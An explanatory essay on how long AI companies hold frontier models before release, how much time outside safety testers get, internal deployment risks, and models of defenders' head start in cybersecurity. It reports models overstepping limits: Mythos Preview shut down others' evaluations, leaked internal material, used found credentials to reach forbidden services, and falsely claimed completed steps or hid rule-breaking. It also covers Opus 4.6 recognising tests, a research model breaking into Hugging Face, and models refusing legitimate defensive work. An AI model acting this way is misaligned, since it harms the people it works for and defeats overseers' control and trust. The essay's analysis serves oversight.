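The fairest way to test for a trend is to compare models from the same company, counting from the reported end of training. OpenAI took between 195 and 225 days to release GPT-4 and between 150 and 179 days to release GPT-4.5. Anthropic took between six and a half and twelve months to release its first Claude, and probably two to five months to release Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both companies became faster, which supports the reader who replied to Lintz. The support is modest because there are only two pairs of models, and one date comes from an anonymous source and another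 from a loose remark.

Part of the change may also come from model size. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were very large for their time, whereas Amodei calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet "a mid-sized model". Smaller models are cheaper to serve and may need less preparation. If companies were releasing more of them, the typical gap would shrink even if they held the largest models as long as before.

More seriously, the comparison covers only released models, so it leaves out those that companies were still holding. In the same essay, Amodei says that AI companies also spend some of their computing power on bigger models, which may be unfinished or take several attempts. Willison mentions rumours of one such model at Anthropic, a larger Claude 3.5 Opus. If companies were holding models for long periods in early 2025, these figures understate the typical gap.

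Long gaps also don't prove the heavy internal use that worried Lintz and Stix and colleagues. OpenAI could have used GPT-4.5 for its own research during the five months between training and release, but how much it did so is unknown. Of the general-purpose models released in 2024 and early 2025, o1 has the most specific report of internal use, but the length of its gap is unknown.

The reader who replied to Lintz also pointed out that if AI progress speeds up, the public falls further behind even if the delay stays the same. At twice the speed, a five-month gap would cover as much progress as a ten-month gap did before.

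## 2025 to spring 2026: how long outside testers had

Outside testers' access periods are better documented than most of the time between a frontier model's training and its release, because these testers are among the few people who use the model before release and can later say when they got it. In 2025, these periods were also the subject of a public complaint about OpenAI.

### The Financial Times report

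On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was then preparing o3, which it released on 16 April. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

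One source recalled that GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A person involved in testing o3 called the haste "reckless" and said OpenAI wanted to release the model faster because there was more demand for it.

The sources also objected to how OpenAI tested its models. Testers can fine-tune a model on specialised data before measuring how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, because ordinary tests may miss abilities that a little extra training would bring out. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind, but the newspaper reported that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints that it later changed before release.

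The six months covered OpenAI's whole safety effort on GPT-4, and nobody outside the company had the finished model for that long, so the figure is not directly comparable to a few days of outside testing.

At least one o3 tester had more than "just days". In the o3 system card, OpenAI writes that METR's work on earlier checkpoints "spanned 15 days". METR's own figure was three weeks, which The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* also reports. METR had therefore probably been at work for more than a week when the Financial Times published its story. Other groups could still have had only days. METR was dissatisfied with the time it had, and said it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time", according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

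### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. It added that there was no agreed standard for tests that involve fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly.

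The point about automation is partly right. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. In that time it ran four sets of biology questions, a test of which requests the model refused, and two sets of longer tasks in which the model used software tools. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the checkpoints by hand. On one of the question sets, which has 322 questions on practical virology, the newer checkpoint beat every human expert who had taken it. GPT-4's first testers had few such ready-made tests.

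Automated tests are less useful for finding problems nobody has thought of. For GPT-4.5, for example, OpenAI (2025) reused difficult prompts from its red teaming of other recent models instead of having people attack the new model directly. It reasoned that the old prompts were still hard enough to be informative, and GPT-4.5 did avoid unsafe answers to only 51% of one set and 46% of another. But prompts written to break one model can miss a weakness that only the next model has.

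By 2026 OpenAI was also using automation to search for new attacks. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, to search GPT-5.6 for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. That much computing would take 10,000 A100s about three days. A company can therefore do far more testing in a week than it could in 2022, as long as a computer can run and score the tests.

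People still have to check the scores. METR measures a programming task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and it estimated the length at which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, succeeds half the time. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. METR's staff read them and decided that 14 were cheating. Counting those as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The staff also read failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving those out raised the estimate to almost three and a half hours.

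The claim that checkpoints are nearly identical is harder to assess, because OpenAI has not published comparisons. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on cybersecurity or on working autonomously. It therefore included the scores from every snapshot in its final assessment of dangerous capabilities, which a tester with access to only one early checkpoint can't do.

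A tester may still learn more from four unhurried weeks with a checkpoint that has had most of its post-training than from a rushed week with the final version. Relying on the earlier checkpoint works if its results are so far below any danger threshold that the remaining training is unlikely to bring the model up to it.

### The documented windows

The table lists how long one outside tester had with each of ten models. The weekday counts are calculated from the published dates or durations, without adjusting for public holidays. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

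| Model and release | Tester | Documented time | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days, from 3 to 9 September | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 10 to 15 | OpenAI; The Decoder |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began 28 days before release | 15 to 20 | miclchen |
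| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release | At most 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | "Two weeks"; 4 to 14 November up to the preliminary report | 9 or 10 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | SecureBio |

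The figures for five of the models come from miclchen's AI-assisted compilation, which quotes the system cards and METR's reports. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the least certain. METR said it did most of the work in a single week, but its report is dated 4 April, more than a month after the release, so some of that week may also have come after the release.

The durations also measure different things. "Three working days" is the time AISI spent testing. The seven days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 run from AISI's first access to the launch, and AISI had to finish before then. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement for that model as "fairly short notice".

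Outside testers' time with models did not decline steadily after September 2024. METR had less time with o1-preview, seven months before the Financial Times story, than with o3. Its time with OpenAI's models then rose to three or four weeks for GPT-5 and fell back to about two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models stayed at about a week or less. The big drop came earlier. Red teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024, and Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro that year.

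Less information is available about testing time after April 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports on GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June, and Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, but not when METR got access to either model. SecureBio writes in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that it tested several checkpoints, including one it was told represented the launch version. OpenAI said it would keep testing GPT-5.6 during a preview period. When testing continues after the first customers get access, the testing window has no clear end.

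### Twenty business days

Two documents from 2025 suggest how long an evaluation should take. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", as miclchen quotes it. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes the same period as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

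The median window in the table is between five and six weekdays, a little over a quarter of 20 business days. GPT-5 is the only model whose window may have lasted the full 20. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August. But METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on 1 August, after 17 weekdays, and it is unclear whether METR had access after that.

This comparison doesn't prove that companies broke a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic released four of the ten models before the EU published the Code in July 2025. The wording of both documents allows for shorter tests, and a company can argue that an update to an existing model is not "substantially novel". METR took roughly this approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already spent three weeks on GPT-5, so it mainly checked whether the new model was a small step beyond GPT-5. A week or two may be enough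 for that kind of check.

The argument is weaker for a model that is close to a danger threshold or scores too high for existing tests to be informative, and both were true of Claude Opus 4.6. It scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and Anthropic said it could no longer track progress with its current cybersecurity tests. The model also scored too high on most of the tests Anthropic used to rule out that a model could automate an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace such a researcher with the tools available then or soon. When existing tests are no longer informative, testers have to design new ones, which takes longer than running old ones.

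### What testers miss in a week

Short tests tend to underestimate a model. Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Finding the scaffold and instructions that bring out the model's best performance is called elicitation, and it takes repeated attempts. METR tested o3 only with simple scaffolds and expected that more elicitation would give higher scores. After six days with o1-preview, METR reported that the model did no better than the best public model it had tested, but METR also said it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. A launch decision depends on that upper bound because the company needs to know what the model might do for a user who has months to work with it.

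Nor is there much slack when something goes wrong. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an unusually detailed picture of a window:

- **4 November:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **7 November:** It received another one.
- **11 November:** It learned that the checkpoint from 7 November was to be considered final.
- **12 November:** It learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
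- **14 November:** It sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected nearly all the results in its published report after the notice on 12 November. It calls the evaluation two weeks long, but it had only about two days between that notice and the preliminary report. It could continue evaluating until it published the final version on 19 November.

SecureBio had no such trouble with GPT-5.5, but it still had to leave out systematic testing of whether determined users could get round the model's safeguards, so it couldn't tell how well they would hold up. This mattered because in some of its conversations a harmless-sounding reason was enough to weaken a refusal. Refusals also limited what SecureBio could learn about the model's abilities. In one set of tasks, which involved designing proteins with specialised software, the model refused so often on most tasks that SecureBio had too few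 complete answers to draw conclusions.

More time would not remove every limit on outside testing. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-4.5 and o3 system cards that tests on a fully trained model let outsiders give only "limited safety assurances", and that testing during development may also be important. The information testers get matters too. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and answered a checklist of questions, such as whether training could have taught the model to hide relevant information. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls that evaluation "a big step forward" and credits both kinds of information. But METR also had more time with GPT-5 than with any other model in the table, so it is hard to say how much the extra weeks contributed to the improvement.

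### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, which left Apollo at most eight weekdays with the second checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest.

To test for deception, Apollo typically puts a model in an invented situation, such as an office where it could secretly break a rule to reach its goal, and watches what it does. In preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. The result therefore does little to show whether the model is well behaved in general or behaved well because it believed someone was watching.

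Overcoming this problem would have required substantial further experiments. Apollo expected developing them to take "a significant amount of time" and decided not to give a formal assessment. In a statement it wrote with Anthropic for the system card, it said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend.

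In its three days, AISI ran an existing set of tasks that gave Opus 4.6 chances to sabotage AI safety research, and saw no sabotage. It warned that the model might behave differently in real situations, and its other results support that warning. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two earlier Claude models that AISI tested. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which one was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. The low rate of mentions therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the tests.

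AISI's 2.3% seems inconsistent with the high levels Apollo saw. The two groups used different scenarios, and Apollo's may have looked more artificial. With more time, they might have found out whether this explained the difference, for instance by running each other's tests.

Even 20 business days might not have been enough for Apollo, which didn't say how long it needed, because the model itself was also difficult to test. But with less than two weeks before the launch, Apollo had no realistic chance of designing new experiments, running them and checking the results. Anthropic had access to the model's inner workings, so it was also able to run tests in which it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising an evaluation.

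*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the system card, criticises Anthropic for treating Apollo's lack of results as a "non-event". That is unfair to Anthropic's disclosure, since the company stated plainly that the work was inconclusive and printed Apollo's explanation. But it seems accurate about the launch, because Anthropic doesn't describe waiting for Apollo or replacing the missing assessment. Some of the other scrutiny came after the release. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 five days later, and METR published its review of that report on 12 March, a month after that.

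Anthropic's own staff were also working "under time pressure" when they used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix problems in the software used to test it. The company thought the danger was small in this case, but acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use this to influence its own test results. It also worried that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

### Does a short window mean a short release gap?

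The evidence doesn't support the idea that OpenAI was now releasing models days after finishing them, though readers of the Financial Times story could easily conclude this. GPT-4.5 is the clearest counterexample. METR had it for only seven days, but OpenAI reportedly released it five to six months after training.

OpenAI's gap between the reported end of training and release was 8% to 33% shorter for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4. Testing time fell by 96%, from six months for GPT-4 to METR's seven days with GPT-4.5, if both figures are taken at face value. That overstates the change, because the six months covered a whole testing programme and other testers may have had GPT-4.5 for longer than METR did. Even so, testing time shrank far more than the release gap.

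This can happen because cutting outside testing saves no time if safeguards or serving capacity take longer to prepare. Companies also start their own tests well before they invite outside testers. OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout GPT-4.5's training, and Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.6. But the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI's own staff also had only days, so early internal testing doesn't fully answer their complaint. The sources may have meant the last round of tests, on a version close to the one released.

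Testers can also have a long window even when the final check is hurried. GPT-4o's red teamers had about ten weeks before its launch, but OpenAI's safety team reportedly had little time to test the model. According to a 2024 report that Windows Central recounts, the company sent invitations to the launch party before that team had run its tests.

The published windows may not be typical either. miclchen's compilation leaves out many models because the length of their outside testing is unknown. METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, but says OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report didn't change any conclusions. It is hard to guess whether the published windows are longer or shorter than usual, because companies have a reason to publicise long ones and testers have a reason to mention short ones when they explain the limits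 of their results.

A testing window does give a minimum for the time between a testable version and release. SecureBio received its first GPT-5.5 checkpoint at least 21 days before 23 April, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), so a testable version existed by 2 April. SecureBio's access ended two weeks before the launch, while OpenAI was presumably still preparing the model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's log dates the final checkpoint, which is rarer. OpenAI had that checkpoint by 7 November and released the model on 19 November, so the gap was at least 12 days, unless fixing the bug meant changing the model itself.

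When METR projected how capable OpenAI's systems might become over the following six months, it allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before the release. That is four times the 15 days METR had between first access and the launch. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything about the length of this internal use. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that allowed a more confident estimate, but the public still doesn't know whether the actual period was longer or shorter than 60 days.

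## Summer 2025 to summer 2026: models used inside companies or by chosen partners first

Companies rarely announce that they are holding back a stronger model than the ones they sell, but two cases became public. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had an unreleased model that did very well in a mathematics contest. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for a model it had decided not to release generally.

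### OpenAI's Olympiad model

In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* on 28 August that the model "will not be released for months". OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three weeks earlier, so its newest public model was apparently weaker at mathematics than one it had not released.

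It is unclear whether OpenAI ever released the Olympiad model, so its release gap has no known end. The company may have trained it further and released it under another name, used its methods in a different model, or dropped it. The public also saw o3's results months before they could use it, but o3 was easy to recognise on release because it kept its name.

A model that can solve Olympiad problems may still be too slow, expensive or narrow to sell, so the wait isn't evidence of a safety hold. Writing about models in general, Delaney and Acharya mention that a company may also hold one back because it gains more by using the model for its own research than by selling it to competitors.

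They also suggested letting cybersecurity firms use the newest models before release, so the firms could find and fix software flaws before attackers had access to the same models. They called this period an "adaptation buffer". Seven months later, Anthropic tried something very similar with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. The company had previously let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic reports that this time it first kept the model out of tools that would let it act on the company's systems, and gave a small group 24 hours to check whether the model might damage them.

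The group ran about a dozen quick sets of tests at once. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's internal programming tools, checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important security keys. The model refused to steal anything. It sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up, but the group found no sign that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own. Research leaders reviewed the findings, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

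The check missed the most serious problems. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. It posted internal technical material on a public website against a user's wishes. In several cases it searched for login details and got into services that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, an early version broke a rule and then seemed to hide what it had done.

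Anthropic gives several reasons why 24 hours was not enough. The worst behaviour was rare and mostly appeared in long working sessions, which automated tests did not imitate well. A small group couldn't try as many kinds of task as the whole staff later did, and the deadline led them to focus on the most obvious failures. Anthropic adjusted the training at several points in response to the incidents, and says it has not seen equally severe misbehaviour from the final version.

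Internal deployment therefore began before the final checkpoint existed. Anthropic described the model publicly on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, so the time between the final checkpoint and the announcement must have been shorter. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck puts the delay between internal use and the announcement at one month and points out that outside researchers at least learned roughly what the model could do.

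Anthropic's staff used the model in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues cite a company figure that it made them four times as productive on average.

### Why the risk starts before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests before release come too late for some of the worst risks. Crash tests before sale suit cars because most of the danger comes from people driving them, but METR thinks a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model in secret, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens, which researchers have to secure long before anyone uses them.

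Theft is particularly hard to deal with because the risk begins as soon as the weights exist and lasts as long as the company keeps them. Cutting off customers who misuse the model or stopping internal use doesn't remove that risk. Delaney and Acharya give an example of how easily access can leak. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

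METR still considers testing before release necessary. It also wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, improve security and monitoring, and tell the public how they manage the risks of unreleased models. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's 24-hour review was a small step towards testing before widespread internal use.

The incidents with Mythos Preview support METR's argument, but they also show why internal use can be valuable. Monitored use by staff revealed problems that the short review had missed, and Anthropic could work on them before more people had the model. The company eventually judged the risk manageable, but it admitted that it had not known how large the risk was when it first let staff use the model, so the outcome partly depended on luck.

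In July 2026 an unreleased model harmed people outside the company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that OpenAI later identified the main cause as an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. More testing can increase the risk before release if testers don't properly isolate a model with weakened safeguards.

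METR has since tried a kind of assessment that does not depend on release dates. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The published conclusions may leave out unflattering details, because companies could leave the pilot without anyone outside knowing and could remove non-public information about themselves. METR plans to repeat the exercise.

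When a model is already in use inside a company or by chosen partners, a long release gap protects people from misuse by the public, but it also lengthens the time they depend on the company's security and monitoring, usually without knowing that the model exists.

### Project Glasswing and Firefox

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a number of organisations that maintain important software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they could use it only for cybersecurity.

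Anthropic says it decided against a general release of Mythos Preview "largely" because of the model's hacking skills. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold the model back.

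"Largely" allows for other reasons, and the cost of running the model may have been one. When Anthropic put a similar model on general sale in June, it charged twice as much as for its Opus models. But a high price doesn't prove that running costs delayed the release, and Anthropic's argument in April was about risk.

The best-known result came from Mozilla. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public had a model of this class. That was roughly ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

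This is good evidence that early access can help defenders, but weaker evidence of how many attacks early access prevented, because nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have found or used. Mozilla also had an easier job than many defenders because it writes Firefox itself and can send fixes directly to users, whereas a hospital has to wait for its software suppliers and then install the updates.

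### Fable 5: general release without the hacking

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June 2026. That was 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview and 105 days after its staff began using that model. Later in June, the US government forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.

Fable 5 appears to be a newer model than Mythos Preview, so neither figure is Mythos Preview's release gap. According to Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but with additional safety classifiers. Only customers who already had Mythos Preview could get Mythos 5. The date Fable 5 finished training is unknown, so its release gap could be much shorter than 105 days.

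The classifiers also kept part of the model's ability from the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work would be affected. She had no clear date for offering Mythos 5 to more people.

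As with Voice Engine, the release date therefore depends on which ability is meant. Anyone could use a Mythos-class model for ordinary programming from 9 June, but most people still couldn't use one for advanced hacking. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page about a later model in the series, still warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available "comes with risks".

### How long should defenders have a model to themselves?

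Landolt and colleagues try to answer this question with a mathematical model that covers 48 weeks. An AI company, which they call the lab, moves first by choosing W, the number of weeks during which defenders have the new AI model and attackers have only the previous one. If W is zero, everyone gets the new AI model at once. The lab can also withhold it from both sides for all 48 weeks.

Defenders then race to fix each vulnerability before attackers exploit it. Defenders have to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, while attackers only have to find it and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Once a patch ships, attackers can often find the flaw faster by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

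Each side can attempt one step on one vulnerability per week. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on which AI model that side has, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average. Shipping a patch always succeeds and takes one week. Adding up these average times, for a single vulnerability and without the attackers' shortcut, shows why a head start matters:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until attackers have an exploit | Weeks until defenders ship a patch |
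|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

If attackers and defenders both get Mythos Preview, both become faster, but the attackers' lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If only defenders get it, they usually ship the patch first.

Users remain at risk after a patch ships because they take time to install it. Landolt and colleagues assume that a patch takes nine weeks to reach everyone, based on an industry average of 63 days, and that the same share of users installs it each week. In their model, attackers with a working exploit do one unit of damage per week while nobody has the patch, and proportionally less as more people install it. Defender welfare is the negative of the total damage, minus a small penalty for each step defenders attempt.

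The lab also loses something by waiting, such as sales, so it chooses W to make this quantity as large as possible:

**defender welfare − c_delay × W**

Here c_delay is the cost of each week's delay. Landolt and colleagues calculate defender welfare for a given window by working backwards from the last week, assuming each side makes its best possible move. They repeat this for every possible window and choose the one with the highest result. A longer window helps defenders, but the lab should stop waiting once another week would reduce the damage by less than it costs the lab.

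For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two vulnerabilities, the best window before public release is 24 weeks (168 days). It improves defender welfare by 3.48 units compared with immediate public release. With c_delay set at 0.05 per week, the wait subtracts 1.2 units (24 × 0.05), leaving a net gain of 2.28. Attacks become about a fifth less frequent.

With only one vulnerability, the median window is 12 weeks. The difference probably arises because defenders can work on only one vulnerability at a time, so they need longer to deal with two. Real defenders face far more than two vulnerabilities but also have far more people, so neither result applies easily to the real world.

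In the same calculation, if attackers and defenders always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview makes attacks more frequent and leaves defenders hardly better off. Defenders gain from having a better model than attackers, at least for a while.

### Why 168 days is not a measurement

Two of the most important inputs were not observed. The first is the probability that each step succeeds. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The personas used benchmark results and system cards to estimate the chance of completing each step in a week. For Mythos Preview, the average estimate for writing an exploit was 26%.

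Landolt and colleagues tested how much the result depended on disagreement among the personas by drawing 150 random sets of probabilities based on the spread of the estimates. A head start for defenders was best in 95% of them, and for one vulnerability most of the windows were between 9 and 15 weeks. This narrow range shows that the five personas mostly agreed, but they all ran on the same AI model and read the same evidence, so they could share the same mistakes.

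At least some of the estimates appear too low. The personas estimated that attackers with Mythos Preview had a 29% chance per week of turning a shipped patch into an exploit, which implies an average of about three and a half weeks. But Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. One success may not be typical, and the test may have given the model more information than a patch would. Landolt and colleagues found that this probability had the least effect on their results, but the effect would be larger if the personas underestimated exploit-writing in general.

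The other input, c_delay, is the cost to the lab of a week's delay, measured in the same units as damage from cyberattacks. It can't be estimated from public data, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values on an invented pair of AI models and looked for those at which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. From these they chose 0.05, which means that a week's delay costs the lab one twentieth of the damage attackers can do in a week with one unpatched vulnerability. A higher value would shorten the window and a lower one would lengthen it, so choosing 0.05 helped to produce an intermediate answer.

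The conclusion that defenders should get some head start is better supported than the estimate of how many weeks it should last. Some head start remained best for Mythos Preview at every cost the team examined, and it was best in at least 80% of random draws for each of the four model upgrades studied. The team says its method identifies a strategy, not "a precise duration".

Anthropic's wait of 63 days rather than 168 therefore doesn't show that it released Fable 5 too early. The comparison also fails because, in the mathematical model, attackers get all of the new AI model's abilities when the window closes. Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to prevent that. If they worked, defenders with Mythos 5 kept much of their advantage after 9 June.

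### When attackers can get a similar model elsewhere

Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers have to use the previous AI model until the lab releases the new one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* drops this assumption. Attackers might steal the weights, train their own model on another model's answers, or wait for a rival company to release something equally good. A head start is then useful only if defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the lab's own public release. The chance of this is:

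**μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

In this formula, μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

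In the paper's illustrative example, defenders take nearly five months on average and attackers take a little over a year. A 168-day window then gives defenders a 58% chance of a useful head start, and a 63-day window gives them a 33% chance. If attackers need only three months on average, the chance for a 168-day window falls to 37%, and withholding the model forever would raise it only to 38%, because attackers usually find a substitute first. In that case, a lab gains little protection by waiting longer and would do better to help defenders work faster.

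These rates are also assumptions, and nobody has measured how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute. The best available clue is a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading models with downloadable weights performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its 2025 tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. A downloadable model of similar ability could therefore plausibly appear within a window of 168 days, or about five and a half months.

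A rival's release can come in stages, as Kimi K3's did. Moonshot opened online access to the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. During the eleven days in between, it could monitor users and block them. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could run a copy that Moonshot could not monitor or withdraw.

Both dates fall within 168 days of the announcement of Mythos Preview. If K3 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, it would have ended the defenders' advantage on 16 July for attackers whom Moonshot didn't block, and by 27 July for those with enough chips to run it themselves. It may not have been as good, because a model can match another at programming or mathematics without matching it at hacking.

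Withholding a model also delays every defender the lab doesn't choose. During the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team needed AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own computers. The incident shows that safeguards meant to stop attackers can also slow down their victims, though *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cautions that this is a single case and that Hugging Face did not name the models that refused.

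The two papers also differ on whether a lab is likely to wait too long or not long enough. Landolt and colleagues think it may release too early, since it pays for the delay while defenders elsewhere get most of the benefit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds that a lab can profit from restricting access, and may hold a model back for longer than is good for society. Heavy internal use makes this more likely. If a model makes a company's own staff four times as productive, the company benefits from keeping it from competitors, and c_delay could be close to zero or even negative.

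## 2025 and 2026: government review and delays by country

Anthropic itself decided how long to keep Mythos Preview from the public. By the summer of 2026, governments were also affecting release dates. The delays that outsiders can document come mainly from European data protection law, American export controls and a request from the US government to OpenAI. The laws that the EU and California wrote for frontier AI have had less effect on release dates. They specify which documents a company must produce and when. None of them sets a waiting period, though Amodei has since proposed one.

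### Laws that require documents

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of training compute. Developers plan their training compute before pretraining starts, so they can send the notice long before release.

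Companies that follow the Act's Code of Practice also write a general safety framework and a detailed Model Report on each model. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains, the Model Report is due when the company puts the model on the market. The company must reassess a model whose capabilities change materially, but it decides for itself what counts as material.

The Commission doesn't have to approve these documents before a launch. They delay a release only if the tests they're based on take longer than the rest of the preparation. The Code's standard of at least 20 business days for an evaluation could cause such a delay, but most outside testers have had far less time.

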